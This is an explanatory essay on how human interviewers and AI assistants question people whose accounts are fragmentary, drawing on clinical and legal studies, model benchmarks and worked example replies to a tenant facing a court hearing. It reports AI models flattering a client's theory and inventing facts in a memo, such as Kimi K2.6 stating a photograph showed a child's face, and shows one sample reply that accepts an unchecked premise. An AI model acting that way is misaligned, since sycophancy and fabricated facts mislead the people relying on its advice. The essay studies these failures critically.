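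The advice to "ask an open question and wait" is thus also a discourse norm. It assumes that people can and want to describe a feeling at length to a stranger. This man did better when the question was about something specific, what had helped, and left the answer to him. If an assistant asks someone to say more about how they feel and gets three words, it could ask "What has changed since last month?" instead of repeating the question.

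Cederberg and colleagues found few other sequences like this one, and those were shorter. One call can't show how many people would react as this man did, but it does show that a short answer to an open question isn't always a reason to ask another.

### Building the account together

In other calls, the patient and the professional worked out the story together. An estate agent on sick leave began with a vague account of having failed in a new position, full of phrases such as "I guess". She started crying when she mentioned the training she had never received. The nurse mostly listened. About five minutes later, the nurse returned to the subject with suggestions, asking whether the stress had caused the sick leave and whether the woman had lacked support.

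Such questions helped here, although textbooks generally discourage them. The patient described checking her work email at home and emailing herself reminders at bedtime so she could sleep. When the nurse suggested that she hadn't received any support, the patient replied that she hadn't received enough. By the end she sounded much less uncertain. She said that too much had been new to her and that she had lacked the knowledge to handle it.

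Cooke's detective also offered suggestions, and the witness at the inquest ended up with a distance in metres that had not come from him. The estate agent corrected the nurse and added details the nurse couldn't have known, which is good evidence that the estate agent was not just agreeing. She had also been able to tell the story in her own words first.

Even so, the nurse influenced the story. She remarked that people new to a job want to show they can manage, and that sometimes it is too much. Her remark turned what had sounded like a personal failure into an understandable case of overwork. This version may be kind and true, but it is partly the nurse's interpretation. If the patient later needed a statement for a dispute with her employer, someone would have to separate what she remembered from what the nurse had helped her conclude.

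In another call, a nurse made it clearer that she was interpreting. A father had described struggling at work after parental leave. The nurse said she couldn't be sure, but it sounded as if becoming a parent had been a turning point, and she asked whether it felt that way to him. He agreed and said more. Like the estate agent's corrections, what he added is better evidence than his agreement.

Practical conditions also affect how much people tell. For *The potential and pitfalls of narrative elicitation in person‐centred care* (2019), Naldemirci, Britten and colleagues watched nurses conduct 14 admission interviews on a Swedish hospital ward. The nurses were supposed to draw out each patient's story and personal goals while completing a form. One man in his late eighties, who was hard of hearing, was interviewed on a stretcher in a corridor. The nurse spoke loudly while colleagues walked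 past, and the goal on the man's form was "Be healthy".

Another man of about the same age had a 67-minute interview with a nurse who had read his records, chosen a good time and allowed silences. He told her he wanted to get back to building model ships and to attend his birthday celebration four days later. The nurse may have stayed longer partly because he had more to say, so the comparison doesn't prove that her method produced his answer. But it would be unfair to conclude from "Be healthy" that the man in the corridor had no particular wishes.

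### When the listener breaks up the account

Doctors sometimes cause the fragmentation they complain about in patients' accounts. *Circling the undefined*, a Swedish study, drew on interviews with 15 resident doctors and with 30 patients born in Somalia, Syria, Afghanistan or Iraq. The residents often found these patients' accounts elusive and unstructured and, short of time, cut them into manageable parts.

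One resident described assessing a stomach ache and a headache separately, finding nothing wrong with either, and stopping there. The resident wasn't sure that this was always a bad idea. Assessing pains separately makes a ten-minute appointment possible, and some pains have separate causes. But a doctor who does this can easily miss an illness that causes both pains, or a worry that connects them. Another resident admitted that a long list of symptoms made each one seem less serious, because someone with that many physical illnesses would probably be too ill to walk in.

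The patients also withheld parts of their stories. Some feared that the doctor would not keep what they said confidential, and some thought that questions about their families had nothing to do with their symptoms. One said that doctors should keep to the patient's problem. Patients who had lived in Sweden longer had got used to such questions. Newcomers might therefore have felt less discomfort if the doctor had explained why the family mattered.

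Both sides also used culture as an explanation when they did not understand each other. One doctor asked a Somali patient why "you Somalis" had pain in the left or right arm. The patient asked whether the question was for her or for all Somalis, since she was the only one there. The doctor replied that a meeting at the hospital had discussed Somali women's arm pain. Knowing about a pattern among patients might be useful, but the doctor could not learn from it what was wrong with this patient's arm.

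These findings come from people's memories of consultations, not from recordings, and the patients and residents came from different clinics. They can't show how often residents broke up an account or whether anyone came to harm. But they are a reason to check whether the interviewer's questions caused the gaps before calling an account fragmentary. If an assistant asks the tenant about rent, then repairs, then the boy's health, the replies may look disconnected because the questions jumped between topics.

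### Asking what the person thinks is wrong

The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman proposed a way for doctors to learn how patients themselves connect their symptoms. In 1978, Kleinman, Leon Eisenberg and Byron Good distinguished disease, the disorder a doctor diagnoses, from illness, the patient's experience of it. They called a person's ideas about the cause, course and treatment of a sickness an explanatory model, and argued that doctors have such models too. Problems arise when the doctor's model differs from the patient's and nobody notices.

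In "Culture, Illness, and Care" (1978), Arthur Kleinman, Leon Eisenberg and Byron Good suggested eight questions for doctors to ask patients. The doctor asks what the patient thinks caused the problem, why it started when it did, what the sickness does and how it works, and how severe it is and how long it will last. The doctor also asks what treatment the patient thinks they should receive, what results they hope for, what main problems the sickness has caused, and what they fear most about it.

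The questions about hopes and fears are probably the easiest to use elsewhere. An assistant could ask the tenant, "What are you most afraid will happen on the 20th?" A tenant who believed a sheriff would arrive that morning might be packing instead of preparing for court, and questions about dates or payments wouldn't reveal that belief.

But patients can find it unsettling to be asked for a theory. One patient in the Swedish study said he had come because the doctor had the knowledge, and he wanted the doctor to take over the medical side. He could take "What do you think caused it?" to mean that the doctor didn't know. Kleinman and his colleagues expected some reluctance, and advised doctors to show genuine interest in the patient's ideas.

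In 2006 Kleinman and Peter Benson complained that some doctors treated an explanatory model as if it were a measurement like blood pressure, and used it to end a conversation instead of starting one. They described a Mexican man in California who was not bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly. The staff assumed that he had a different cultural understanding of the disease. An anthropologist found that he understood it very well, but drove a bus for low pay, often at night, and had no time to bring the boy in. An open question about what made it hard to come would have been more useful than a theory about Mexican beliefs.

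The American Psychiatric Association included a related set of 16 questions, the Cultural Formulation Interview, in the 2013 edition of its diagnostic manual. The questions cover how the person understands the problem and its causes, what makes it better or worse, which parts of their background matter, and what help they have tried or want now. For example, the clinician asks how they would describe the problem to family or friends. The clinician asks each person about their own background instead of looking up the beliefs of a group.

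In 2017, Roberto Lewis-Fernández and colleagues reported a field trial of the Cultural Formulation Interview with 318 patients and 75 clinicians in six countries. Both groups generally found the interview acceptable and useful. The clinicians were less convinced that it was practical, but they became faster and more positive after using it once. The trial had no comparison group given an ordinary interview, so it couldn't show whether this one led to better diagnoses or helped patients recover sooner. Research on the interview has mostly examined whether people like it and can use it, and there is little evidence that it improves care.

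The question about family and friends may still be worth borrowing. Someone who can't think how to explain a problem to a doctor or an assistant has often already explained it to somebody else. If the assistant asks "What did you tell your sister about the paper?", the tenant can recount that conversation rather than answer as if filling in a form.

### In the clinic and on the screen

Clinicians can notice things that people don't put into words. On a ward, a nurse can see that a patient is in pain or frightened. In the Swedish phone calls, the nurses couldn't see the person, but they could still hear a sigh, a long silence or someone starting to cry. Someone reading typed answers can't see or hear any of this. If the man who struggled with the nurse's questions had typed his answer, he might have written "optimistic, sort of happy, contributing something", which looks like a cheerful list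 without the pauses and the loud breath.

Some of the nurses on the ward also read a patient's records in advance, so they didn't have to repeat the emergency room's questions. Relatives or carers could add what a patient with memory problems had forgotten. An assistant may have no such information unless the person types or attaches it, and it can't examine a sore arm.

Typing prevents interruptions, and it also lets the person delete a sentence that came out wrong, look up the date on a letter, or list their concerns before anyone chooses a topic.

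British researchers built an online form for patients to fill in before seeing a doctor. They report in *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form for GP consultations* that it worked best for people who were comfortable with technology and had worries that might otherwise have stayed hidden. These patients felt that their doctors were better prepared and dealt with their problems better. As the researchers improved the form, the share of patients who completed it after getting a text message rose from 15% in the first practice to 50% in the third. A practice that relied on the form alone would probably learn least about people who find typing or technology hard.

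## How well do current models question people who are hard to interview?

Researchers usually test a model's questioning with a *simulated user*, a second language model instructed to play a client or patient. They can then run the same case many times and change only the person's manner, which would be hard with actors and impossible with real clients. But real people may not behave the way the simulated user is instructed to.

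### One case, four kinds of client

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed test of this kind, built from 461 published court cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under American law. Legal experts wrote the facts of each case twice, first in everyday language as the client understood them, then as the court found them. The simulated client is given only the first version.

In one case, a factory paid an injured worker 4,000 yuan under a settlement signed the day the worker left hospital. The client believes the agreement is invalid because the factory applied pressure. The court cancelled it for gross unfairness instead, because the worker had signed before the disability was assessed and without knowing that the factory had applied for official recognition of the injury the day before the signing. To give good advice, a model has to find out the order of these events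 and what the worker knew when signing.

The model under test sees only the client's opening sentence and which country's law applies. It can send the client up to ten messages and then must write a legal memo. A panel of three other models compares the conversation and the memo with the court's version, and with lists of questions and legal points that experts wrote for the case. Legal experts checked 422 of the panel's decisions about those lists and agreed with 95.5% of them.

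Each case runs four times, with a different type of client each time. The cooperative client is calm and organised. The dependent client is anxious, defers to the lawyer and wanders off the subject. The withdrawn client distrusts the lawyer and gives short or evasive answers. The adversarial client is blunt and pushes their own view. The client's beliefs about the case are the same in all four runs. In the settlement case, the withdrawn client offers fragments such as "it was at the factory", and may not mention the dates or documents unless the model asks for them.

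The table gives results for four of the 26 models, averaged over the four styles.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the memo mentions | 83.7% | 73.2% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Experts' questions the model asked | 57.6% | 39.9% | 35.5% | 37.6% |
| Facts the memo treats correctly | 58.3% | 51.8% | 53.1% | 48.9% |
| Legal points the memo addresses | 54.1% | 42.5% | 34.8% | 35.8% |
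| Memo claims with support | 93.4% | 84.1% | 87.3% | 86.8% |

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, came first with a headline legal reasoning score of 0.562 out of 1, which is the average of the third and fourth rows. The second row best shows how well a model questions people, because a memo can also mention facts that the client volunteered.

Part of the low score for questions comes from the lists. In a case about police who did not enforce a restraining order, the list includes getting phone records by subpoena and questioning officers under oath, which no model can do in a chat with the client. The list for an inheritance dispute has 15 items, most of them with several parts, but the model has only ten messages. Zhang and colleagues give no scores for human lawyers, and the specialists Smith recorded in Utah missed important facts too, so we can't conclude from its 57.6% score that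 GPT-5.5 questions people worse than a lawyer would. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the other companies' models is more informative, because they were all scored on the same lists.

Companies have released stronger models since then, which may do better. In the test, some newer versions asked more of the right questions than older ones. DeepSeek's share, for example, rose from 30.8% with V3.2 to 35.9% with V4-Pro. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models barely changed. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, asked 56.3% of the questions, almost as many as GPT-5.5, although its score for legal reasoning was lower (0.499). Claude Opus 4.7 asked about as many as Claude Opus 4.6. So a model can get better at legal reasoning without getting much better at interviewing.

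Comparisons over a longer period are harder. *LeCoDe* (2025), a test based on real legal consultations, found that GPT-4 and Qwen-max brought out only 35.9% and 39.8% of the key information. It used different cases and scoring, so its figures can't show how much models have improved.

### Why quiet clients are harder than hostile ones

Models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones. The largest drops were in gathering information and in the reasoning that relied on it. Results with adversarial clients were much closer to those with cooperative clients. Zhang and colleagues chart these drops but don't give the numbers.

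The likely reason is that an adversarial client still talks, while dependent and withdrawn clients leave more of the work to the interviewer. Someone who says "Listen to me" and insists on their own version supplies facts while arguing, and the lawyer learns where the disagreement lies. A dependent client answers whatever the lawyer asks but doesn't know what matters, so a fact the lawyer doesn't ask about may never come up. A withdrawn client may dodge even the right question.

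The limit of ten messages probably makes this worse, because a client who reveals one fact at a time uses up the messages. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because in both failed conversations that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, the model stopped after eight messages.

It is also unclear what makes the dependent client difficult. The instructions tell this client to be anxious and deferential, but also to go off on tangents or "talk in circles". The cooperative client speaks as if giving a briefing at work. A model could do worse with the dependent client because the account is circular, because the client never corrects a wrong assumption, or both.

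### Two consultations that went wrong

In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 advised a dependent client who thought an employer had underpaid a bonus. The client claimed to be a deputy finance manager whom the employer had treated as an accountant. The model asked about the contract, the rules on performance pay, changes of position and salary records. It asked 75% of the experts' questions, and its memo mentioned 95% of the facts and supported every claim. Yet the memo treated only 10% of the facts correctly and addressed none of the experts' legal points.

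The model adopted the client's theory that the case was about unpaid wages and an unauthorised change of job, and it read an entry on a pay slip as evidence that the employer admitted owing the money. It should first have checked whether any contract or policy promised the bonus, and whether the job title determined the amount. It also gave too little attention to whether a related company had become the employer for part of the period. The client needed to hear that the claim would probably fail.

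Zhang and colleagues call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what a user believes or wants. Here the model asked many reasonable questions rather than simply agreeing, but it used the answers to build up the client's theory instead of testing it.

In the second case, Kimi K2.6 advised a withdrawn client about an online post that accused someone of abusing a child. The client said the post had violated the child's privacy and reputation, but gave short answers and avoided the most important facts: whether the person who posted the photograph had hidden the child's face, whether the post gave a name, and whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. The model asked about screenshots, links and the account behind the post, but did not press for those facts.

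The model then wrote in its memo that the post showed the child's face and real name, and that the accusation was false. According to the court record, the photograph was masked, the post did not clearly identify the child, and there was a child-protection reason for reporting the abuse. The memo mentioned 81.8% of the facts but treated none of them correctly. The model had filled the gaps in a fragmentary account to make a complete story, and everything it added favoured the client.

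An assistant could make either mistake with the tenant who has the court paper. It might accept the sister's advice about keeping rent back and start collecting proof of the broken heating, without checking whether local law lets tenants withhold rent. Or it might read "heating off, kept some back" and write that the tenant complained to the landlord and got no reply, though the tenant never mentioned a complaint. If that goes into a court statement, the tenant may have to defend something that never happened.

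However, the test gives an advantage to a model that doubts everyone. The experts usually chose as the client someone whose case the court had at least partly rejected, and the court corrected or did not accept the client's version of about 69% of the facts. A model that doubts everyone could badly mistreat an asylum seeker or a tenant whose account is true. Asking for the contract or the date tests an account without assuming it is wrong.

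### Unclear answers from patients

Tests of medical interviewing have found a similar weakness. In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 adults and had 12 models interview them, one question at a time. An evaluator model took off points for failures such as repeating a question or ignoring an uncertain answer.

The models scored between 4.43 and 4.99 out of 5 for asking questions, but only between 2.57 and 3.32 for handling unclear answers. Nearly all of them failed to deal with an uncertain answer in more than 90% of cases. In an invented example, a patient says, "I think they found something on my heart once," and the model thanks them and asks about allergies. The allergy question is a good one in itself, which may be why the models scored so high for asking questions.

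Models also left out much of the patients' medical history. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score but omitted past medical history in 92.8% of cases. Newer models weren't consistently better at handling unclear answers. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5 (3.22 vs. 2.75), but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4 (2.61 vs. 3.22).

Five medical experts reviewed 120 consultations and broadly agreed with the automatic scores. But a simulated patient can only give information that is in the hospital record. If the record doesn't show what the doctors found about the patient's heart, no follow-up question will produce a clear answer. The model should still note the uncertainty in its summary, since a real patient might have a letter at home with the answer.

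*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared a model with clinicians interviewing simulated psychiatric patients, some of whom were guarded or played down their symptoms. On average, the clinicians marked half of the points on an evaluation form as unclear or not addressed. The model marked substantially fewer that way. Part of the difference may be that the model covered more of the points, but the researchers thought the clinicians were more willing to withhold judgement when a patient had not given clear information.

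The clinicians also sent some messages without a question (9% of the total), but every message from the model contained one. The model therefore can't have offered the kind of very short encouragement that helped the Swedish nurse's patient tell her story. With only 16 interviews, the study can't show whether the guarded patients would have said more if the model had sometimes stopped asking questions.

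### When should a model stop asking?

More questions are not always better, and may not help with a withdrawn client. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models could tell when to ask again and when to answer. It used 6,120 short dialogues that each began with an ambiguous request and a clarifying question. A simulated user then replied in one of six ways. The model was supposed to ask again after four kinds of reply, and to answer after a precise reply or a refusal to clarify.

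| User's reply | Right choice | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 69.2% | 48.7% | 36.8% | 96.6% |
| Vague or partial | Ask | 81.9% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 36.5% |
| Off the subject | Ask | 89.1% | 94.5% | 96.1% | 60.3% |
| Contradictory | Ask | 82.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% | 42.4% |
| Factually wrong | Ask | 69.9% | 83.7% | 93.7% | 38.8% |
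| Refuses to clarify | Answer | 40.7% | 14.5% | 35.6% | 72.9% |

The percentages show how often each model chose correctly. Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too soon. That fits Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that answered most people regardless of what they said. But Gemini and Claude mostly made the opposite mistake. They nearly always asked again after a vague reply, but they also kept questioning many people who had already answered precisely or declined to say more.

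All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the individual scores matter less than the pattern. A test that used only vague users would have rated Gemini and Claude as excellent, even if they simply asked every user another question. The actual test also treats all refusals alike. If the tenant won't discuss money, an assistant should stop asking about it, but may still need to know whether they plan to attend the hearing.

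### Using what the person has said

A good question doesn't help if the model mishandles the reply, and Su and Healey (2026) argue in *Clarification Is Not Enough* that this is now the main problem. They trained two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about company accounts. If someone asks for a product's net sales without giving a year, for instance, the model should ask which year they mean.

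Before the training, the models almost never asked questions. Afterwards, they asked in about 70% of the cases where they should have. But when they did ask, one model's final answers were right only 28% of the time, and the other's only 18%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model got credit for asking any clarifying question, even about the wrong thing. If it asked the wrong question, the simulated user answered "irrelevant", and the model then could not get the missing information. The same models were right on only 38% and 36% of the questions that needed no clarification, so they also handled the accounts themselves poorly. In the bonus case, which is a clearer example, a much stronger model got good answers but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

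In 2025, Philippe Laban and three colleagues tested how models perform when information arrives bit by bit. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when a model received the full instruction at the start. The models often guessed at a complete answer too early and then stuck to their mistaken assumptions.

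When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, the models did almost as well as with the original instruction. So the main difficulty was that the pieces were spread over several messages, rather than that they were fragmentary. The tenant's fragmentary message might therefore cause a model less trouble than a tidy conversation in which the tenant mentions the hearing in the sixth reply, after the model has given advice about repairs. Repeating the earlier pieces before the final answer recovered part of the lost performance, which is a reason for an assistant to restate the whole situation before giving advice.

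Later research supports this, though less directly. All ten models that Luo and colleagues tested chose less accurately on the second turn than on the first. Part of that drop comes from the study's design, because every dialogue began with an ambiguous request, so asking was always right on the first turn. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) examined people talking to models about simulated health problems, and found that the models' weaknesses in sensitivity and in structuring the conversation were more apparent in longer conversations. It did not include doctors doing the same tasks.

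### When real people ask the questions

The best evidence about members of the public comes from a trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford first reported in 2025. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

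When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did no better than people without a chatbot, either at this or at choosing the right kind of care.

Both sides contributed to the failure. People often left important details out of their messages, even though they had a written description in front of them, and the chatbots did not always ask for what was missing. Sometimes a chatbot suggested a relevant condition, but the person didn't include it in their final answer. Better questions would have helped to get the missing details, but whether people include a relevant condition in their answer also depends on how clearly the chatbot explains which possibilities matter.

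These models are old, and the participants were not ill. Someone in pain might make more effort, or might find it harder to type a clear message. The comparison between people and models is still a useful warning that a model can be able to give the right answer and still fail to help the person who needs it.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with simulated users in place of the people. The simulated users did better, and their results did not predict the people's results well. This is a good reason to suspect that the legal and medical tests with simulated users make interviewing look easier than it is.

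### Changing the order of an account

Most of these tests vary how much people disclose, how willingly they disclose it, or whether it is true, but they seldom vary how people organise the same information. Laban and his colleagues deliberately split their instructions into pieces that would make sense in almost any order, so they learned little about accounts whose meaning depends on order. In the tenant's story, for example, it matters whether the heating failed before or after the first short payment.

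Some researchers have changed the wording instead. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote expert legal questions as a calm non-lawyer might put them, then as a distressed one might. Of three leading models, some did about as well with everyday wording while others did significantly worse. Distress occasionally helped, because it added emphasis that made the point clearer. Other tests vary dialect, but neither kind of test shows how models do when the main point comes last.

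*LegalWorld* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. It simulates Chinese lawsuits from the first consultation to the appeal, and gives each client a high, medium or low level of "narrative organization". Clients at the high level tell events in order and separate the main facts from the details, while those at the low level jump about and repeat things, so the lawyer has to draw out the important facts over several turns. But the paper's main comparison of six models as lawyers doesn't separate the results by level, so we can't tell from it which models best handle a disorganised client.

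The researchers checked whether the setting changed how clients talked, using 50 simulations and another model as the judge. When they lowered only the client's narrative organisation, its rating fell from 9.0 to 8.0 out of 10, but the rating for legal knowledge also fell, from 8.0 to 7.2. A client instructed to know little about law but to tell the story well also received 7.2 for legal knowledge.

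The simulated client may have made less informed statements when told to be disorganised. Or the judge may have taken disorganisation as a sign of ignorance, much as some of Cazden and Michaels's listeners guessed that a child who told a topic-associating story was doing badly at school. Either would be a problem for a test meant to change only the order of an account.

On this scale, chronological order also counts as the skilled way to tell a story. The tenant who begins with the boy's asthma would therefore rank below the one who begins with the lost hours in January, although they report nearly the same facts.

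## When and how should an assistant ask about an account that is not an orderly story?

Some of the models in these tests answered too soon, while others kept questioning people who had already given a clear answer. So an assistant has to decide whether a question is worth asking before it works on the wording. A simple rule from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is to ask when the expected improvement in the assistant's answer outweighs the burden on the person.

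### What a question is worth

Take the tenant's message in scraps, with its line "paper came tues, 20 march". Suppose the assistant thinks the paper is a letter from the landlord with probability 0.7 and a court paper with probability 0.3. Advice that fits the paper is worth 10 points to the tenant, and other advice is worth nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

If the assistant answers at once, it should treat the paper as a letter, and its advice is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. If it first asks a question that establishes what the paper is, its advice is worth 10, minus the burden of the question. Asking is therefore better if the burden is below 3. This burden includes the tenant's time, the trouble of finding the paper and any reluctance to share what is on it. Decision theorists call the difference between 10 and 7 the expected value of perfect information.

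People don't always answer accurately. Suppose the assistant asks, "Is it from a court?" Tenants with a court paper always say yes, but half of those with a letter also say yes, perhaps through gratuitous concurrence or because the letter looks official. Out of 100 such tenants, 30 have a court paper and say yes, 35 have a letter and say yes, and 35 have a letter and say no. Letters outnumber court papers even among those who say yes, so the best guess is "letter" after either reply, and asking the question doesn't improve it.

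An assistant that believed every yes would give fitting advice to 65 of the 100 tenants, compared with 70 if it had not asked and had assumed that each tenant had a letter. In this example, asking helps only if fewer than about 43% of the people with letters say yes.

"What does the top of the page say?" may still work, because "yes" doesn't answer it. The tenant has to copy the words, and is unlikely to type "Notice of Petition" just to be agreeable. Some tenants won't have the paper with them. If one in five don't, and the assistant has to guess for them, its advice is still worth 9.4 on average before subtracting the burden of asking.

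A tenant who mistakes a court paper for a letter may lose their home, while one who prepares for a hearing that doesn't exist loses an afternoon. The second column below therefore gives the first mistake a value of −40, instead of the 0 used for both mistakes so far.

| Average value before subtracting the cost of asking | Every mistake worth 0 | Missing a court paper worth −40 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as a letter | 7 | −5 |
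| Treat it as a court paper | 3 | 3 |
| Ask "Is it from a court?", then give the best advice | 7 | 6.5 |
| Ask a question that settles it | 10 | 10 |

With the higher stakes, an assistant that has to answer at once should treat the paper as a court paper, even though a letter is more than twice as likely. A question that settles the matter is now worth asking if the burden of asking it is below 7. Even the flawed yes/no question is now worth up to 3.5, because a "no" rules out a hearing. That figure assumes nobody with a court paper says no. If one in ten of them did, the question would be worth only 2.

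The assistant can also avoid choosing between the two by saying briefly what to do in either case. Suppose this advice is worth 8 whatever the paper turns out to be. It is especially useful alongside a question, because some people never come back. If one tenant in five leaves without answering, a question alone is worth 8 on average, and a question with the advice is worth 9.6.

An assistant can't know such numbers exactly for a real tenant. A rougher test is whether any likely answer to a question would change the assistant's next piece of advice. Knowing exactly how much of February's rent is missing would not change the advice to attend the hearing, so that question can wait.

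In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) proposed estimating how uncertain a request is by having several different models answer it and a program group the answers by meaning. If nearly all the answers fall into one group, the request is probably clear. Yang and colleagues measure the spread by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. If seven of ten models explained a landlord's letter and three explained a court paper, the entropy would be about 0.61 using natural logarithms. This is above their threshold of 0.45, so the result would count in favour of asking.

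To choose between questions, they simulate a reply to each one, have the models answer again, and prefer the question that reduces the entropy most. They also use another model to judge whether essential information is missing, because models can agree on an answer even when the request is incomplete.

This is a sensible way to find gaps, but entropy doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be. A seven-to-three split has the same entropy whether a mistake would make the tenant lose an afternoon or a home. The method will also overrate the question "Is it from a court?" if the simulated tenant always tells the truth.

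### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The first version included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", as shown in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. By February 2025, the guideline also included stating assumptions, according to the list of rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Neither wording includes a way to recognise when a question is necessary.

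In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the model should work out which actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions as appropriate. This advice is close to the decision rule, because a wrong assumption about whether to delete files does much more harm than one about how to sort them.

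OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model should cover all the readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and seek clarification as needed. It should also check with the person when they might not endorse the request on reflection, but it shouldn't privately decide what they "really" want and act on that.

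Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. The tenant's request could easily be a difficult case if they asked only for a firm letter telling the landlord they won't pay any more rent until the heating works. Under this guidance, the assistant should probably mention the hearing, warn that withholding more rent could make things worse, and ask whether the tenant still wants the letter. It shouldn't write a softer letter without telling the tenant.

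Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. Anthropic wants Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. On long tasks it does alone, Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay of stopping to wait for a person, though a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

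These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a line quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

### Before the first question

An assistant should read the whole message before deciding what kind of problem it describes. Deena's teacher settled on the coat too early, and an assistant could make the same mistake with the boy's asthma.

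The assistant can then put the events in order itself, whereas a lawyer who asks for a time line leaves that work to the person. The assistant will make mistakes, though.

*Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026) shows what such mistakes look like. The researchers asked 16 people to describe their daily routines to a voice assistant that was looking for a good time to suggest a walk. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and a smaller model helped turn each person's account into a diagram of events, places and free time. The researchers then showed each participant the diagram and asked what was wrong with it.

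People had often mentioned things out of order or described one activity inside another. One explained that coding, a meeting and a deployment were all part of a single user study, but the system had "identified them as four independent things". It also stored "office" and "workplace" as different places. The system left out one person's dinner and moved another's walk from after dinner to before it. Another participant, who had said they started studying at 2pm, found the hours from 2pm to 6pm marked as free.

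The researchers sorted the participants' feedback into 221 comments. Twenty were about missing information, 20 about events in the wrong order and 16 about inaccurate times. These are counts of comments rather than mistakes, so they don't give an error rate, and a current model would probably do better. But the comments are a good reason for an assistant to show people the order it has worked out, at least where the order matters.

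The same study supports marking unknown facts as unknown. Participants often knew only roughly when they did things, and the system sometimes turned these rough times into exact ones, which Jayasiriwardene and colleagues call "invented precision". Other participants left facts out because they assumed the assistant already knew them. With the tenant's scraps, the assistant should record that the heating went off, but mark as unknown the date and whether the tenant told the landlord. This is better than filling the gaps, as Kimi K2.6 did when it wrote that a photograph showed a child's face.

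An assistant should give urgent help before asking most of its questions. The tenant can act on "go to the hearing" before the assistant understands the rent. But early advice has to remain provisional. The lawyer who advised Polly had a reasonable first idea, and his mistake was to keep it after she mentioned a year in jail.

Next, the assistant can choose a type of question that suits the account. An open invitation suits someone who seems to have more to say. A specific question is better for someone who writes very little, or who has already given a short answer to an invitation, like the Swedish man on sick leave. When the answer is on a piece of paper, asking for the words is usually easier and more reliable than asking for a description of them. A choice of a few topics may help someone who doesn't know where to begin.

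The assistant should normally ask for one thing at a time, though the evidence for this is indirect. Aboriginal speakers who answered yes to either-or questions often meant only the last option, and a reply to a message with six questions can be just as hard to interpret. Someone who has all their papers in front of them might still prefer a list, which the assistant can give if asked.

### Four replies

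The message that tells the story in order looks complete, so a careless assistant might start advising on the repair:

> You're right to hold back rent until your landlord fixes the heating. It would help to take dated photos of the radiators, send him a written request, and keep the withheld money in a separate account.

This accepts the sister's theory without knowing whether local law allows it. It also leaves out the hearing, which the tenant mentioned quite plainly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and the sister's advice is an unsupported premise until someone checks it. A better reply would be:

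> It's important to go to the hearing on 20 March, even if your landlord tells you not to bother. If you don't go, you could lose the case before anyone hears about the heating or your hours. It would help to get free legal advice before then. It's best not to keep back any more rent until you've checked the rules, because they depend on where you live. Which town or city is the flat in?

The tenant's location is a good thing to ask about first because much else depends on it, including where the tenant can find a lawyer. The assistant might next ask, "What does your landlord know about the heating?" The tenant has said that the landlord hasn't fixed it, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that he knows it's broken. "How did you tell him?" would assume that the tenant had told him.

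With the account that begins with the boy's asthma, a poor reply can sound very caring:

> I'm so sorry about your son. Does he have an inhaler? Is there any damp or mould in his room? And could you tell me everything in the order it happened?

The assistant has picked the first topic, ignored the last one, and then asked the tenant to rearrange the account. But the opening still matters, because the tenant wrote that the boy "can't breathe right in the cold". If that is happening now, it is more urgent than a hearing in nine days.

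> If your son is struggling to breathe right now, he needs emergency medical help first. Otherwise, the court paper is more urgent than the repair, because missing a court date could mean losing the flat. It's important to be there on the 20th. It would help to tell a lawyer about the heating and your cut hours before then. Could you copy out what the paper says? You can leave out names and the case number.

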